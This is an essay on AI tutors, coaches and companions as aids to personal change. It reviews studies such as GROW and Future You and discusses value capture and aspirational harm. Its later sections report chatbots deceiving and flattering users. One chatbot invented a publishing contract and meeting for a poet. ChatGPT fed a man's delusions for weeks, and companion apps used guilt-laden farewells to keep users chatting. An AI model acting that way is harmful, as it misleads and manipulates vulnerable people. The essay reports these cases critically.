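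A test of whether students love a subject would have to look at what they do when nobody requires anything of them. For example, it could look at whether a student works on a problem no one assigned six months after the course, and whether it bothers her when a proof works but she can't see why.

This gap in the evidence matters especially for strict tutors. A tutor that set an hour of questions every night could leave the student tired of mathematics and still look successful because her exam score rose.

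### Whether September's choice should bind tonight

Suppose that in September the student told her tutor never to give her a solution, even if she begged, and tonight she is begging. Her instruction was much more specific than the listener's general request for help with quartets, and she foresaw this situation. If the tutor gives in as soon as she asks, choosing a strict tutor achieved nothing.

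She also has reason to doubt her own judgment of how much the answer will help her. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had not been allowed AI how much it would have improved their scores on the later test. They predicted 25.5 percentage points on average, but the actual effect was 3.9. Students who had been allowed AI came much closer, predicting 3.0. Experience seems to have corrected their expectations, so the student may understand her own needs better tonight than she did in September, before she had used the tutor.

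She may also know things tonight that she couldn't have foreseen. Perhaps she has been stuck for two hours, and another guiding question would only repeat what she has already tried. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* found no earlier research on whether guarded tutors adapt their help as a student stays stuck. A tutor that lacks information can make an impasse worse. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), programming students with a Socratic assistant that couldn't see the context of their problem sent it an average of 11.1 queries per problem, compared with about four or five in the other conditions.

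Study mode lets an adult choose strictness but does little to hold her to it. Universities can do more by requiring study mode in some ChatGPT workspaces, and parents can have a teenager's new chats start in it, always or during set hours. The teenager can't change a parent's settings but can unlink the two accounts, which notifies the parent, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. These arrangements serve an aspiration only if the student shares it. A parent who imposes study mode is much like the adult who decides that a child should learn chess.

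The notification is an interesting idea for adults, though. The mathematics student might ask her tutor to tell a friend whenever she switched it off. She could still leave at any time, but knowing that a friend she had chosen would find out might be enough to make her try the problem once more.

Refusing outright is the most literal way to respect her September instruction, but it may send her elsewhere. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, 15 percent of 132 students used another chatbot during the experiment. The figure was 23 percent among those whose Socratic assistant had access to the context of their problem and 9 to 15 percent in the other conditions, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the student gets her proof from another chatbot, her own tutor will have no record that she needed it and can't help her understand it.

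A delay would burden her less. The tutor could promise the full proof in fifteen minutes, or as soon as she has written down one attempt. The wait gives her time to reconsider if her wish for the answer is a passing impulse, and she still gets the proof if it isn't. One trial that Contractor and Reyes mention offered AI tutoring only after students had attempted each problem, but none of the results above isolate the effect of waiting. She could also get around the attempt requirement by typing nonsense.

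The evidence is best for hints. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners toward using the same AI tool in a particular way, for instance by withholding answers or requiring them to take notes. In four of them, the steering raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. Students who used the guarded tutor in Turkey scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those who used the open chatbot. In one of the other experiments, written guidance led students to paste in questions less often but did not raise their exam scores.

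Giving the student the answer as soon as she asks shows the most respect for what she wants tonight, but it also makes it easiest for her to give up on what she wanted in September. The tutor can respect both wishes by requiring a little effort before it gives the answer. Her earlier choice gives it good reason to offer a hint first, remind her once of what she asked for, and have her write a line of her own. That choice doesn't justify refusing her indefinitely, since she is entitled to withdraw the instruction.

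So if she asks again after the hint, the tutor should show her the proof. It could include the picture of the dots and suggest that she try to rebuild the argument from memory the next day. If she asks for solutions every night for a month, it should find a calmer moment to ask whether she still wants a strict tutor. If her course forbids handing in a proof that an AI wrote, honesty toward her instructor is a separate reason for the tutor not to write her homework.

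## AI coaches and companions as aids to self-change

A mathematics tutor can check a proof, but an AI coach for the short-tempered parent cannot see how he behaves in the mornings and has to rely on what he tells it. Most such coaches therefore ask him what he cares about, what he will do about it this week and, later, how it went.

### One cycle of coaching

GROW, a coach for university students, covers the whole cycle (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, *GROW*, 2026). It begins by asking a student about her course, her personality and how she copes with setbacks, then takes her through a values exercise. In each of four areas (work or education, relationships, personal growth or health, and leisure), she names what matters to her and rates from 1 to 7 how close her recent actions come to it. In a sample conversation, a student called Miya says she values success in her studies and gives herself a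 3.

The coach then helps Miya set a goal that is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant to her and time-bound. She wants to feel less stressed and thinks of playing her guitar. After a few questions from the coach, she settles on ten minutes a day for a week. When the coach asks what would help on busy days, she decides to keep the guitar near her bed.

GROW can then put check-ins in her calendar, one halfway through the week and one near the end. It waits for her to return and report. If she has struggled, it reminds her why she chose the goal and asks whether she wants to keep it or change it. She can also pause the goal or give herself more time. The reminder and the question draw on Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, which encourages people to act on their values even when they have difficult thoughts and feelings.

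Miya already knows what being calm is worth to her, so her plan is self-cultivation. The cycle is harder to apply to an aspirant. Suppose the parent says he wants his children to feel that he has time for them, rates himself a 2 and resolves to get up fifteen minutes earlier on school days. At the first check-in, he reports that he got up early every day and spent the time on email. He has met the goal without becoming any more patient. The coach could suggest that he spend five of those minutes sitting beside his daughter while she ties her laces, and then ask him what he noticed. His answer would be harder to chart than the time he got up, but it would better show whether he is learning to notice what a patient parent would.

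Shah and colleagues first showed GROW to five professionals, including three clinical psychologists. They then recruited 35 students, excluding anyone with more serious symptoms of depression, and 30 completed a one-week trial. Afterward, 87 percent of the students rated the coach helpful for their goals and 80 percent for their well-being. Scores on a well-being questionnaire had hardly changed by the fourth day but then rose by about 0.45 points by the end of the week, and roughly 70 percent of the students finished with higher scores than they started with. The trial had no control group, and several students mentioned midterm exams, so the rise could reflect novelty or a change in workload.

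One student complained, "It always agrees with me... I wish it asked more questions." Constant agreement would be a serious fault in a coach for an aspirant. If the parent reports that he stayed calm all morning and the coach simply congratulates him, the sighing in the hall will never come up.

### Trials with comparison groups

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) report a larger trial with the comparison groups that GROW's trial lacked. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three career goals for the coming month in one of three ways. One group just typed in their goals. Another first answered written questions about their work, what energized them and their priorities. The third discussed similar topics for about 22 minutes with Leon, an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

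Two weeks later, the 323 people who returned and passed the attention checks rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.02 with no support, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.45 with Leon. Leon's advantage over no support (0.33 standard deviations) was statistically significant, but its advantage over the questionnaire was not. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stopping to think, which a questionnaire can also prompt.

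Leon did make people feel more accountable for their goals than the questionnaire did. But it had no detectable effect on self-concordance, which measures how far someone pursues a goal out of interest or conviction rather than guilt or outside pressure. If the parent behaves better only because he will have to report to a coach, his resolve may fade without one, as Alcibiades's did whenever he left Socrates. Schimpf and colleagues point out that everyone in the trial chose their own goals, which left little room for self-concordance to increase, and that it may matter more over months than over two weeks.

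More encouragingly, about 40 percent of the goals people set with Leon had nothing to do with their careers, compared with 11 to 13 percent in the other groups. Schimpf and colleagues had told Leon to help with career goals but to follow people's own priorities if they had different ones. A conversation may thus bring out concerns that would not come up on a form. For example, a parent who came for help with punctuality might end up talking about his daughter.

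The longest comparison with human coaches is a 2025 trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues, which lasted a year and included 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes. Half were referred to trained human coaches who worked remotely, and half to an automated program. According to *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, the program combined a phone app with a digital scale and sent personalized advice and reminders. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that 31.7 percent of the AI group and 31.9 percent of the human-coached group met a combined target for weight, physical activity and blood sugar. Allowing for chance, the AI program could still have been about eight percentage points worse, but that was within the trial's margin for judging it no worse than human coaching.

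*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* also reports that people in the AI group were more likely to start and complete their program and had higher median physical activity. This is good evidence that an AI coach can help people change their habits about as well as a human coach can. But the trial had no group without coaching, so it doesn't show how many people would have met the target on their own. Weight and blood sugar also don't show whether anyone came to love exercise for itself, as Katsafanas came to love running.

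The parent's problem may suit AI less well. *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* found that AI coaching had more consistent benefits for physical activity, while human coaching had more consistent benefits for psychological well-being and stress, although the differences were small. *DigitalCoach* (2026), a study of people learning computer tasks, found a wider gap, with task scores rising by an average of 55 percentage points with human coaches and 32 with AI coaches. Across 30 sessions, learners tended to gain more when the coach put more of its effort into finding out where they were stuck, and less when it put more into direct instructions. These are only correlations, and learning patience differs from learning a computer task, but they suggest that the parent might gain more from a coach that asks what happened before advising him.

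Between them, these trials measured progress toward goals, well-being, health, habits and skill. None tested whether people came to value something new, or whether such a change lasted.

### Hearing or meeting an improved self

Some other systems show people a version of themselves who already has what they want, rather than asking them to describe it as Leon does. *AI Twin* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents one for people learning English. A learner practices a conversation, such as ordering coffee, with an AI partner. If she says, "I want one hot latte... medium size," the system rewrites this as "Can I have a medium hot latte?" and plays it in a clone of her voice. The AI partner then replies to the improved sentence. The design draws on the "Ideal L2 Self", a learner's image of herself as a fluent speaker of a second language.

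Twenty Korean adults tried three versions of the system in a session of about an hour. One played reworded speech in a clone of the learner's voice, one played the same kind of rewording in a neutral voice, and one gave written corrections. On a six-point measure of emotional engagement, which covered enjoyment, interest and freedom from anxiety, the cloned voice averaged 4.83, the neutral voice 4.77 and the written corrections 4.03. Both spoken versions scored significantly higher than the written corrections, but the difference between the two voices was not significant. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of gentle rewording than for that of hearing an improved version of oneself.

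There was more support for the idea in the interviews, where 13 of the 20 participants said their own voice was the most motivating. One said it made them think, "I could speak like this too," but also felt timid on hearing how large the gap was. Others preferred the neutral voice because it gave them someone to look up to. Park and colleagues did not measure learning, but nine participants thought the cloned voice supported it best, and nine chose the written corrections. The AI partner answers the improved sentence, so a learner does not find out whether a stranger would have understood the original.

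A similar tool could take what the parent said at ten to eight, reword it calmly, and play it back in his own voice. He would hear himself say, "That lace is tricky. Shall I hold the loop?" This might persuade him that he could talk that way. But speaking fluent English is largely a matter of saying the right things, while a patient parent also has to notice that the child is struggling.

In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) let people aged 18 to 30 chat with a simulation of themselves at 60. Each user described their life and hopes in a questionnaire and uploaded a photograph, which the system aged. A language model then made up memories for the older self. If a user hoped to teach biology, their older self might be a retired teacher who told them about a struggling student who finally passed. The researchers compared the simulation with a generic chatbot, with the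 questionnaire alone and with no activity beyond the surveys. The table gives the average change in each group, on seven-point scales, immediately afterward. Future self-continuity is the sense of being connected to one's future self.

| Group | People | Change in anxiety | Change in future self-continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated older self | 73 | −0.68 | +0.42 |
| Generic chatbot | 103 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
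| Questionnaire about one's life | 76 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Surveys only | 92 | +0.21 | 0.00 |

The older self increased continuity significantly more than any of the alternatives. It also reduced anxiety more, although its advantage over the generic chatbot just missed statistical significance. It did not significantly improve optimism, self-esteem or attention to future consequences. Pataranutaporn and colleagues concluded that imagining the future may not be enough to make people pursue their goals.

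In a follow-up, also called *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) assigned 92 people to talk either to a simulation of their older self, through text, a cloned voice or a talking avatar, or to a neutral voice. All three versions increased continuity by 0.60 to 0.76 points more than the neutral voice did. But after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, mood and hope were no better than in the neutral-voice group. With only 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

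Pictures of an older self can change behavior. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a study in which bank customers who saw such images were 16 percent more likely to pay into a retirement account. But most people already understand why they might want money at 70, while the listener does not yet understand what she would gain from loving quartets. A simulated older listener could tell her that the effort was worth it, but the language model would be making this up from her own hopes and what other people have written about music. The 2024 system's instructions also described the older self as successful, so it would encourage nearly anyone, including people who would do better to stop. A convincing older self might also help bring about the future it describes.

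### Whether an endlessly patient companion can teach patience

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer conversation and emotional support, often through a character who seems to know the user. Suppose the parent talks to one every night after the children are asleep. It never sighs or interrupts, and it will listen to the story of the missing shoe as often as he wants to tell it. He might learn patience from it, or he might just enjoy being treated patiently.

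He could use it to rehearse. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 American adults to comfort AI characters who had, for example, lost a job or a parent. Each person had three conversations of about four minutes each. Between conversations, some received feedback from an AI coach, some watched short videos by a communication expert, some had both and some had neither. Of those who had only the AI coach, 21.6 percent improved by more than measurement error was likely to explain, compared with 9 percent of those who had only the videos and 2.9 percent of those who had neither. People who had the AI coach asked more about the character's experience, acknowledged feelings more and gave less unwanted advice. A language model scored the conversations, but independent human raters tended to prefer the ones it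 scored highly.

Kumar and colleagues also found almost no relation between how empathetic people said they were and how well they expressed empathy. After 87 percent of conversations, people believed they had shown a good deal of understanding, but the language model rated them as having done so effectively in only 9 percent. The parent may have the same problem. He feels for his daughter when the lace comes undone, but says, "It's only a shoe." In rehearsal he can try other responses without his daughter hearing the bad ones.

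A companion could also help the parent reflect. Some of the students who used GROW found it easier to share personal things with an AI because it would not judge them. The parent might tell a companion, before he could tell his partner, that he likes how quickly the children move when he shouts. After admitting this, he can think about how the shouting harms them.

But a person shows patience when somebody tests it. The characters in the experiment were sad and wanted comfort, and none of them behaved like a child who refuses to put on a shoe when the parent's shift is about to start. An app could play a stalling five-year-old, which would be much better practice than a companion who agrees with everything the parent says. But the parent would know that he could close the app, that he wasn't really late and that nobody would cry, so most of what makes him lose his temper would be missing.

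A real child also needs things from him. When his daughter wants to tie her own laces, being patient means giving her five minutes that he wanted for something else. An AI companion never needs his attention at an inconvenient moment. After months of conversations that are always about him, he might find other people's demands harder to bear. Therapy is also mostly about the client, and people learn a great deal from it, but clients have to accept that the therapist ends sessions on time and goes away in August.

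The companion is also a poor example to imitate. It stays calm without effort because it is never tired or in a hurry. The parent would learn more about patience under pressure from watching a nursery teacher get twelve children into their coats.

There is little evidence on whether this carries over to human relationships. Kumar and colleagues tested people only in further conversations with AI characters, a few minutes after the feedback. They did not study families or close friends, whose shared history affects what sounds comforting. The evidence of harm is also limited. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a proposal for designing AI that supports people's development, cites research suggesting that convenient artificial companionship may gradually displace human relationships for some users. Kumar and colleagues cite similar concerns about dependence and lower well-being among people who rely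 heavily on chatbots for support, though lonelier people may also be more likely to rely on them. A better test would randomly assign parents to rehearse with an AI or not, then three months later ask their partners and children how the mornings are going.

On present evidence, rehearsal can probably teach the parent what to say and what to listen for, but he will have to practice patience itself in the hallway. His sessions with the companion should therefore be short and tied to real mornings. On Sunday he could choose one sentence to try, and on Monday evening he could tell the companion how his daughter responded. He should also ask his partner how it went, because partners shape one another and his heard him.

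### When success would mean leaving

If the coaching works, the parent should need less of it. Piumsomboon proposes that an AI's support should fade as a person becomes more capable. But a company that makes money from advertisements or from each extra message earns less when the parent uses the coach less. A flat subscription weakens this conflict of interest because the fee is the same however often he talks to the coach, though the company still loses the fee if he cancels. The conflict is greatest for someone who aspires to spend more evenings with friends and fewer with an AI companion.

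Usage figures can hide the conflict, because users who have met their goals and users who have given up may both stop logging in. When GROW became optional after the fourth day, 11 of the 30 students kept using it daily, five used it intermittently, six used it once or twice and eight stopped. Most of those who cut back blamed their workload, but some stopped because they felt they had achieved their goals. A company that counted only log-ins would treat both groups as lost customers and might send them the same reminder.

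GROW's dashboard has a small version of this problem. Its check-in consistency indicator rises when a student talks to the coach often and falls when she stays away. Shah and colleagues meant it to prompt reflection, and one student said it made them more productive. It may well help in the first week. By the sixth month, however, a falling score could mean that a student is managing without the coach, and the dashboard would make this look like neglect.

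Commercial companions can put more direct pressure on people to stay. In 2025, the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and two co-authors examined how popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting after they had said goodbye, out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The study does not show that the companies intended this, since a model could have learned such replies from fiction or other people's conversations. But a company that rewarded its model for longer conversations would have little reason to remove these replies.

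In the experiments, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that wants long-term revenue might avoid them. Long use is a bad sign when people continue because the app makes leaving difficult, but they may also continue because it is useful to them. Someone with prediabetes may need support for years, and the listener may still want an app to find recordings for her long after she has come to love quartets.

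A company could reduce the conflict by charging a fixed price for a twelve-week course, with no automatic renewal. The parent could also ask the coach at the start to check every month whether he still needs it, and to suggest a week without it if he is unsure. That week would show whether he can be patient without reporting to anyone. A simpler test is whether the companion says goodnight, as it should, when he says one night that he has to go because his daughter is calling.

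## How an AI can come to define the aspiration

A companion app that says goodnight when it should may still have told the parent, over many evenings, what a patient parent is like. An aspirant with only a partial idea of a value cannot check most of what she hears about it, so she defers to people who seem to know more. This is usually sensible, but whoever fills in the rest of her idea also helps decide what she will end up wanting. An AI can have this influence even if nobody at the company that built it has any view about quartets or parenting.

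An AI can come to define a person's aspiration in at least five ways. It can name her vague wish, turn the wish into a score, predict who she will become, lead her to a larger ambition through praise, or supply the few ideas of a good life she chooses from.

### Naming a vague wish

Suppose the parent tells an AI coach that he wants mornings to stop feeling like a fight. Planning requires a more definite goal, so the coach replies that he seems to want better emotional regulation and suggests breathing exercises. He accepts the phrase because it sounds more expert than his own and fits well enough. The coach builds its weekly plans around the phrase and stores it for later conversations. Within a month he uses it himself, and he calls a morning good if he kept his temper, even when he paid no attention to his daughter.

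His original sentence could also have meant that he wanted to enjoy his children's company, or to stop being the only adult who looks for their shoes. With its phrase, the coach partly identified what he wanted and partly decided it for him, and he had no way to tell how much was the coach's decision.

Help with naming a wish can also be valuable. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) imagines a frustrated lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. A colleague asks whether she always saw herself working as a lawyer, and thinking about it leads her to a desire to paint. Brown allows that the conversation in a sense constructed this desire. But the colleague asked an open question, and the lawyer thought of painting on her own. If he had told her she was obviously a painter at heart, she might have agreed just as readily, and it would be harder to say whose idea it was.

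The best evidence that an AI's wording can change what people think comes from experiments with writing assistants. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) cites two such studies. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favor one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterward. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts in two experiments with more than 2,500 people writing about other public issues. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias did not reduce its effect.

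The researchers biased these assistants on purpose. They also surveyed people soon after they finished writing, so the results do not show how long such shifts last. And the participants were giving opinions, not describing personal goals. But most adults have already heard both sides of the debate about social media, whereas the parent has hardly begun to say what he wants, so he is probably at least as easy to influence.

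### Turning the wish into a score

Once a wish has a definite name, an app can count something related to it. This may lead to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. A person starts with a rich value that is hard to put into words. An institution or a device gives her a simplified version, often a number, which is clearer and easy to compare from week to week. She begins to make decisions by the number, and in time it replaces her original value.

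Suppose the music app gives the quartet listener a discovery score, with one point for each new quartet she finishes. In the first month, the score gets her to explore. By the third month, she chooses short quartets on busy evenings and avoids the slow movement she has twice abandoned, because returning to it would earn no points. Unlike the child who played chess for candy and knew he wanted candy, she thinks she is pursuing her interest in quartets, and her rising score seems to confirm it.

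Her case is in one way worse than ordinary value capture. A runner obsessed with his weekly mileage can remember what he used to like about running, and the memory may bring him back to it. The listener has never fully held the value that the score simplifies, so the score may become her idea of what it means to love quartets.

Ammann applies to AI a related idea from Nguyen, value collapse, in which explicit measures weaken people's ability to improve their own values. What people value affects what they notice. A measure defines what matters more sharply, so people pay less attention to anything it excludes. But people seldom describe a value correctly on the first attempt, and they improve the description by noticing what it leaves out. Ammann calls this capacity to learn from mistakes "error metabolism", a term borrowed from the philosopher William Wimsatt. When people attend mainly to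 the measure, they notice fewer of its mistakes, and it comes to dominate their reasoning. For example, teachers and students who concentrate on grade averages may become worse at recognizing curiosity or wisdom.

Ammann expects AI to intensify this effect, partly because AI pursues a stated measure more thoroughly than people do. Someone who reads job applications may be struck by a candidate who meets none of the criteria, and realize that the firm needs a different kind of employee. An AI that ranks applications by those criteria will pass over the candidate, and the firm won't discover that need. People can also use AI in nearly every area of life, including to choose a hobby or a community.

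Ammann does not want people to abandon measures altogether. Grades, for instance, let people compare a student's work in subjects as different as mathematics and history. People may even be able to spell out a value in a way that makes mistakes easier to notice. The music app could try this by asking the listener every few weeks what her score has missed.

A score can also shape an aspiration when the aspirant never sees it. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts on social media. It adds the probability that the user will like a post, three times the probability that she will comment on it, ten times the probability that she will share it and four times her expected viewing time. It then subtracts points for likely clickbait, low-quality news and fake accounts. Brown objects that such behavior reveals little about people's second-order desires. The formula has no term for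 the listener's wish to like a quartet more than she does. A system that used it could lead her to whatever taste was easiest to instill, as in the ambient drone example.

In six experiments published in 2016, the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin found that measuring activities such as walking and reading could lead people to do more of them but enjoy them less. Measurement drew their attention to output and made the activities feel more like work, which could also make people less likely to continue. But these were activities people could already enjoy. A listener who is often bored has less enjoyment to lose, and a score might help her through the early weeks, as chocolate helped Callard's music student.

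### Predicting who she will become

An adviser that keeps a model of someone's aspirational self has to guess at the parts she has not described. The adviser may end up determining her values in trying to describe and extrapolate them, which Lang calls the interference problem. She may assume that the adviser knows her better than she knows herself and believe something false that it tells her about who she is. If she then acts on that belief, it may become true.

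Suppose the app tells the listener after three months that she is someone who uses music to unwind. She had thought she was learning to hear something difficult, but the remark seems perceptive, and she gives up on Bartók. The app then offers her gentler music. A year later her listening history contains almost nothing else, so the description looks accurate. Nobody can tell from the history what she would have come to like if the app had not made the remark.

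Lang expects the risk to depend on how often and how trustingly someone consults the adviser, how it communicates, and how vulnerable the person is. Someone who occasionally asks it a question out of curiosity faces little risk. The risk is much greater for someone who trusts it as Otto trusts his notebook. Otto, a character in a well-known thought experiment, has Alzheimer's disease and relies on the notebook as his memory. Isolated or impressionable people are also more at risk, while a skeptical person with a close community has some protection.

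Lang suggests letting users choose how strongly an adviser may influence them. For users with no firm preference, the adviser should be cautious by default, which could mean communicating only in text and stating facts as neutrally as possible. But this default would not protect the listener from a remark like the one about unwinding, which is short, neutral in tone and apparently factual. It would be safer for the app to report which pieces she had played and let her decide what they showed about her.

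Lang supports the concern with research on automation bias, the tendency to give machines more authority than they deserve. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues published more direct evidence from laboratory experiments in 2013. They showed people a made-up prediction of how much they would like a television program and presented it as coming from a recommender system. People who saw a high prediction rated the program higher after watching it than people who saw a low one. A change in one rating doesn't establish a lasting change in taste, but if an invented number can affect how much people say they enjoyed a program they have just watched, a description of the listener's character could affect how she hears a quartet.

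A prediction can also take up a good deal of someone's life without coming true. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes Micky Small, a screenwriter who had started using ChatGPT to outline and workshop her scripts while studying for a master's degree. In the spring of 2025 the conversations changed, and Small spent two months in what the article calls "an AI rabbit hole". A general promise that she would find love might have done little harm, but a chatbot that knows someone well can make such a promise seem specific to her.

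### Praising her into a larger ambition

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a man in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts as a security guard and spent his spare time reading and writing poems. A chatbot became a rare reader who answered him at length, praised his work and was available whenever he wanted to talk. Over several months, it told him that his poems were worthy of public inscription, then claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) plus 30 percent of the royalties. It told him to meet an agent at a real place in his town to sign the contract.

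He prepared carefully, but the meeting never took place. When he realized the chatbot had made up the contract and the appointment, he printed more than 500 pages of their conversations and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. Ji's source is a 2025 report by Gao in the Chinese magazine *Phoenix Weekly*, whose title Ji translates as *The Days and Nights of a Security Guard Deceived by AI*. Sixth Tone's *AI Hallucinates Flight Refund, Sparking Memes in China* briefly mentions what is evidently the same case. In its version, the assistant offered to sign his poetry under the company's name.

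The invented contract was the most obvious deception, but months of praise had made it easier to believe. Someone who writes poems after a twelve-hour shift may well be an aspirant, working toward something in poetry that he can't yet fully see. A good reader could have helped him by saying which lines were vivid and which were derivative. The chatbot instead offered the prospect of money and public honor, which MacIntyre would call external goods. If the man began to write in order to get them, his aspiration was turning into an ambition. The chatbot had supplied both the ambition and the false evidence that he was about to achieve it.

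Aspirants are easy to mislead with praise because they can't yet judge their own work. Praise for an early attempt makes a grander goal seem reasonable, and the plans for that goal then attract more praise. Ji cites research suggesting that language models can favor agreeing with users over challenging them. Companies that profit from long conversations have little reason to correct this.

Nolan (2025) describes a similar case in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, an article for Fortune's Chinese edition. Allan Brooks, a small business owner in Canada, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula with unlimited potential, and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs over 300 hours of conversation. Brooks had no history of mental illness, but he remained in a paranoid state for about three weeks, until another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped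 him out of it.

Reporters wrote about these men because their cases were extreme, and a milder case would attract no attention. The parent might tell his AI companion about one good morning, hear that he is already a wonderfully patient father, and stop asking his partner how he is doing. The companion can easily encourage him, but it hears only his account and, unlike his partner, cannot see what he is like at ten to eight.

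### The illusion of opting

Ji uses the guard's story to introduce the illusion of opting, in which a person appears to be making a meaningful choice about her life while losing the abilities she would need to make one. Ji adapts the term from Ullmann-Margalit's idea of opting for a new life. For Ji, someone who opts has to understand that she is closing off some futures, and be able to question or revise the one she is considering before making it her own.

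Selecting an option demands much less of a person. A student could ask an AI which career would suit her and choose from a ranked list of five. She might never ask why those five were on it or how the system had measured what would suit her. Ji thinks she may have converted to this future, by adopting it as her own before she had room to test it, or drifted into it by accepting one suggestion after another, even though an observer would think she had chosen it. Unlike Ullmann-Margalit's converts, she may feel no pressure.

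Ji's other example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to have made the training valuable. Within a few years, AI has also automated simpler programming tasks and increased competition for junior jobs. Nobody has deceived the student. The example makes the concept look too broad, because long before chatbots existed, students were preparing for jobs that would disappear, and a careers office can also offer an arbitrary list.

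The concept is more useful for identifying the narrower fault of presenting an open question about what to value as a forecast. A system might correctly estimate that the listener has an 80 percent chance of still playing quartets in a year. She cannot learn from that estimate what it would be like to love them, or whether she should want to. If the app offers the estimate as a reason to continue or stop, it makes her decision look more settled than it is.

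Ji has no data on how often this happens, but gives a good reason to expect it to harm some people more than others. Someone with a well-read aunt and a patient teacher can compare an AI's advice with theirs. The guard had few people to ask, so the chatbot's opinion of his poems counted for more, and he had less money and time to spare if it was wrong.

### Narrowing what people can imagine

The guard's chatbot misled one man about his own poems. Fazelpour and Magnani consider what happens when a few systems supply many people with their pictures of a good life. They start from the idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that something offers a particular person. Stairs offer most adults a way to climb, but not someone in a wheelchair. Similarly, shared concepts, images and stories offer people ways to imagine who they could be, which Fazelpour and Magnani call aspirational affordances.

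People easily imagine the kinds of future they have often seen, and those futures can seem more likely and attainable. They may not consider others at all. The parent might ask an AI to describe a patient father and read about a soft-spoken man who kneels to his child's eye level and names her feelings. Plenty of patient fathers are loud, joke constantly and never name a feeling. If the parent is naturally more like them, he may decide that patience is not for him, or spend a year imitating someone else's manner.

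The effect also depends on the person. Someone may not notice a possibility, or may notice it and turn it down. A college advertisement can promise a fulfilling career, but whether a reader pursues one depends on her education, money and support. Fazelpour and Magnani therefore think researchers have to study who uses an AI and in what circumstances, as well as what it produces.

The term aspirational harm was introduced for cases in which AI distorts or reduces the available concepts and images so much that people are less able to imagine possible selves, other futures or ways of reaching them. This can happen without any insult or unfair treatment. A system that always shows women as nurturing makes other ways of being a woman harder to picture, even though it doesn't portray women as inferior and the pattern may be statistically accurate.

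The first case is a hypothetical career-advice system that tries to encourage girls to enter science and technology by showing them successful women. But it emphasizes a single career path and one kind of person, who is resilient and thrives in male-dominated workplaces. The system replaces a stereotype with a narrow ideal, and a girl who would have made a good engineer in some other way may not recognize herself in it.

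Fazelpour and Magnani quote a prompt that the University of Delaware suggested for setting goals. Students fill in their field, interests, values and aspirations, and ask the AI to "visualize their ideal life" at some future date, such as five years ahead. An aspirant can fill in the blanks with only a few uncertain words, so the AI will have to invent much more of her ideal life than it would for a student who can say precisely what she wants.

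A second case suggests what a system may add to a person's request. Iranian schoolgirls had joined protests against compulsory hijab laws and wider restrictions on women. Fazelpour and Magnani asked the image generator DALL-E, through ChatGPT, for a picture of Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040. The system expanded the request into a much longer description, with holographic tablets, drones and self-cleaning uniforms. The girls were still wearing hijabs, which in one description had interactive displays. The system added a great deal of new technology but kept the social rules that the protesters wanted to change.

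Fazelpour and Magnani present this as an informal test, not a systematic audit, and do not claim to know the cause. The request did not mention politics, and a few pictures from one system cannot show how other systems would respond. But the test does show how much detail a system can add to a one-sentence request.

Researchers have measured sameness more carefully in other kinds of AI output. Fazelpour and Magnani cite evidence that AI can give each person more varied ideas while making a group's ideas more alike. In a 2024 experiment with 118 people in India and the United States, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI writing assistant moved Indian participants toward Western writing styles. When people wrote about their favorite food or holiday, the assistant tended to suggest pizza and Christmas.

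These findings make it plausible that AI advice about how to live is similarly uniform, but they come from creative tasks and short pieces of writing. Researchers could test this directly by collecting a thousand people's descriptions of who they hope to become, then checking whether an AI's advice to them is more alike than the advice from their own friends and teachers. They would also have to see what people did with the advice, since sameness matters less if people ignore it.

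Fazelpour and Magnani give several reasons to worry more about AI than about books or films. An AI adapts its pictures to each user in private conversations, where nobody else can criticize them. Advertisers and filmmakers use AI too, so its influence extends to people who never open a chatbot. And because a few companies control the main systems, an accidental quirk in one system can reach a very large audience.

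Lang is less concerned about concentration and expects many personalized advisers to be safer than a single central one. Fazelpour and Magnani doubt that personalization helps much, because users still choose from what the same underlying models offer. Their doubt seems justified for aspirants, since personalization works with what users say about themselves, and an aspirant can't yet say much about the self she hopes to become. The vaguer her wish, the more the answer will depend on the model's defaults.

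### How often conversations carry this risk

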